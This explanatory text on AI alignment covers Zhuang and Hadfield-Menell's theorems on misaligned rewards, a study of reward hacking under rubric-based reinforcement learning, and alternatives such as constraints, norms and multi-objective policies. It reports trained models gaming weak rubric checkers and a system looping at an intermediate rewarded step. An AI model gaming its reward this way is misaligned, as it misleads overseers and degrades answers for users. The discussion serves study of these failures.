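So far every quality that matters has had a place in the formula. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when some are missing. They make four main assumptions:

- People's utility rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.
- The reward rises with some attributes and ignores at least one.
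- The system keeps improving the reward until it gets as close to the maximum as it can.

The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute the reward ignores ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it further, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one and get a higher score.

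Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts with a lot of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below 0.

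| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the reward and the utility rise together, so someone who checked the system midway would have good reason to trust it. With further training, the reward keeps rising but the utility falls below its starting level.

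The loss is small here because well-being can't fall below 0. The second theorem concerns attributes that can get much worse. Suppose the site can increase engagement, x, by running down well-being, y, so that x² + y = 100. If utility is x + y, it is 10 when x is 10, −280 when x is 20 and −9,800 when x is 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions, utility eventually falls below any given level, provided an ignored attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the conditions require that any large enough change to the world be either impossible or undesirable. They hold, for instance, if further gains in each attribute matter less and less relative to what must be given up for them.

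The theorem's assumptions are strong. Developers stop training long before the limit and penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The theorem also assumes that the system can always trade an ignored attribute for a rewarded one, but some ignored attributes improve along with the rewarded ones, as patients' trust might improve with accuracy.

One way to avoid this is to stop the system from changing anything the reward ignores, so that every gain in reward is a real gain. But the website starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and the system cannot improve on that while diversity and well-being are fixed at 7, so it would achieve nothing. It is also hard to protect many attributes when nobody knows what they are.

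Another solution is to keep updating the reward. At each stage, people reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. At the start these are revenue and engagement, since both are scarce. Midway, all four attributes are equally worth improving, and people should switch the system off. This works only if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their corrections.

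The two escapes work best together. People can reward the attributes that are most and least worth improving, hold the others fixed, and repeat. The website could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process leads to the best possible outcome if utility and the resource limit are suitably regular.

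A reward can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that gets a large reward for reaching its final goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the system also gets a twentieth of that reward for a useful intermediate step, it can collect more reward by staying at that step forever. Zilberstein and colleagues avoided this mistake in the heart study by asking people about results instead of means.

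### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Recent experiments with rubrics have produced the pattern Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predicted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. During training, a single language model checked the trained model's answers against each rubric. Afterwards, three stronger models from different companies rechecked them against the same rubrics.

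When the training checker was weak, its scores rose steeply while the panel's soon levelled off. The researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the checker on which the whole panel disagreed with it. For medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. The weak checker often accepted half of a two-part requirement or gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied. With a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

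A better checker can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. The panel compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medical prompts with the strong checker. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
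| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% on checking that claims were true or that something was absent. HealthBench's rubrics are less lopsided, at 76% and 23%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The shared resource, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, may be an answer's space and the reader's attention.

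All the judges were language models and may share blind spots. The researchers ran training only once in each setting, and they present the link between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline in quality as a correlation. Still, the same judges reversed their verdict when they judged without the rubric, which is hard to explain if the rubric measured quality well.

### Values without a common measure

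A more complete rubric would help with these failures, but some critics think the problem is treating preferences as the objective at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject four common assumptions: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents should do so, that an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences, and that a system with many users should satisfy their combined preferences.

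One of their main objections is that preferences can be incomplete. Suppose a patient can't say whether Fast or Careful is better, because a shorter wait and a more reliable decision seem too different to compare. An indifferent patient would choose Fast as soon as it became slightly more accurate. If this patient still can't choose, they aren't indifferent, and no utility function represents their preferences, because it would have to rank one option higher or rank the two equally.

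A range of weights can represent this patient's preferences. If the weight on speed could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, Fast is better at one end of the range and Careful at the other, and slightly improving either option doesn't change that. But a system trained on a single reward needs a single weight, and whoever picks it decides a question the patient left open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore consider learned rewards suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale.

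Many psychologists concluded from elicitation experiments that people construct preferences from reasons and values. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two answers has applied one standard and may well prefer the other answer overall. Reward training often fails to distinguish a judgment by one standard from an overall preference.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that developers who don't know how to weigh dignity against historical truth only move the problem elsewhere by letting people vote. Its example is a system that has to decide whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Removing the post scores well on protecting children and badly on preserving history. Leaving it up scores badly on the child's dignity, but well on preserving history and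 on access to a picture in the public domain. Leaving it up wins by two to one if we count the points in favour, but neither option is acceptable if any point against an option is a veto.

A vote would replace this calculation with many private ones, because each voter has to weigh the same values. The developer still has to decide who votes, what to ask them and how to count the answers. Baum and Slavkovik want developers to state such choices openly and let people challenge them, but they don't reject voting for either reason. A vote can make a decision more legitimate even when it doesn't make the moral question easier.

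A utilitarian could answer that a system has to do something in every case, and that whatever it does trades some values against others. If nobody writes down the weights, the trade-off remains but is harder to inspect. If a group's choices satisfy the premises of Harsanyi's theorem, some set of weights describes them anyway. On this view, the rubric experiments show the danger of maximising the wrong utility function, and a better one would include conciseness and truth.

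This is a good reason to be explicit about trade-offs, but it doesn't fully answer the objections. Harsanyi's theorem assumes complete preferences, so it can't supply weights for a patient whose preferences are incomplete. Omitting even one attribute may also be enough to cause harm, and nobody can be sure that a list of attributes is complete. A utilitarian might accept this and still support limits on what a system may do, because a limited system with an imperfect objective could produce more utility than an unlimited one.

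### Constraints, norms and written principles

In Baum and Slavkovik's model of moral decisions, a system rules out the impermissible options, then chooses among the rest. This prevents a large gain in helpfulness from outweighing a serious harm. But giving harm absolute priority would stop a medical chatbot from working, since almost any advice has some chance of hurting someone. The developer therefore needs a threshold, such as a 1% chance of serious harm. If the system maximises only helpfulness below that threshold, a risk of 0.9% counts no more against an option than a risk of 0.1%, so strong training may push the system up to the limit. Constraints can also conflict and leave no permissible option, as the vetoes did with the photograph.

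Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards for a system's role, such as being a good assistant. They think everyone affected should negotiate these standards. At the clinic, patients and managers might agree that equally urgent cases go in order of arrival and that nobody moves up by complaining. They can accept such rules without agreeing on how much speed is worth. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes a related argument by comparing rewards with contracts, since neither can cover every situation. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, human workers rely on what their community considers wrong, and the paper argues that AI systems will need a technical way to do the same.

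Norms need interpretation too, and two norms sometimes conflict in the same case. The content of norms may also depend on who had the most power in the negotiations, as did the weights that Baucells and Sarin derived from compromises.

Developers can write such standards down. Mahmoud and colleagues describe an early method, Constitutional AI, in which one fixed set of principles guides training on every task. But when principles serve as a reward, something has to score how well each answer follows them. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. The list worked less well than rubrics for individual prompts because it missed what each question needed. They weighted every criterion equally, so this is only weak evidence against a carefully written set of principles.

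### A menu of policies

A developer can also leave the final trade-off to the people it affects. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that keep a separate reward for each objective and learn a set of policies, each best for a different trade-off. Users or their representatives then choose one, and can switch later without retraining the system. In one such system, the AI watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, it apologises, revises its estimate of what they want and picks another policy.

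Learning many policies separately may be impractical for very large models. Vamplew and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation, in which a developer trains one copy of a model for each objective and then averages the copies' parameters in whatever proportions the user wants.

How the developer builds the menu affects which policies it includes. Training one policy for each of many sets of weights would leave out the version of Balanced that gave each group 0.45, because that version lost at every ratio of weights in Harsanyi's sum. Yet some people would want that compromise. Vamplew and colleagues note that other formulas can capture such preferences, but these formulas make training more complicated.

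The number of possible weightings grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the weights can change in steps of 10%, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Most existing methods are efficient only with about two to four objectives, while one well-known psychological theory lists ten basic human values. Somebody has to shorten the list of combinations before anyone can choose from it, and they may leave out options that others would have wanted.

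A menu of policies suits a chatbot because each user can have a different one, but the clinic's patients and managers have to share a policy. Vamplew and colleagues suggest a vote or a formula for such cases. One formula sorts the stakeholders' utilities and gives the lower ones more weight. With 0.7 on the worse-off group and 0.3 on the other, Balanced scores 0.50, Fast 0.41 and Careful 0.31. But the clinic can only tell which group is worse off if it has already put both groups' utilities on a common scale.
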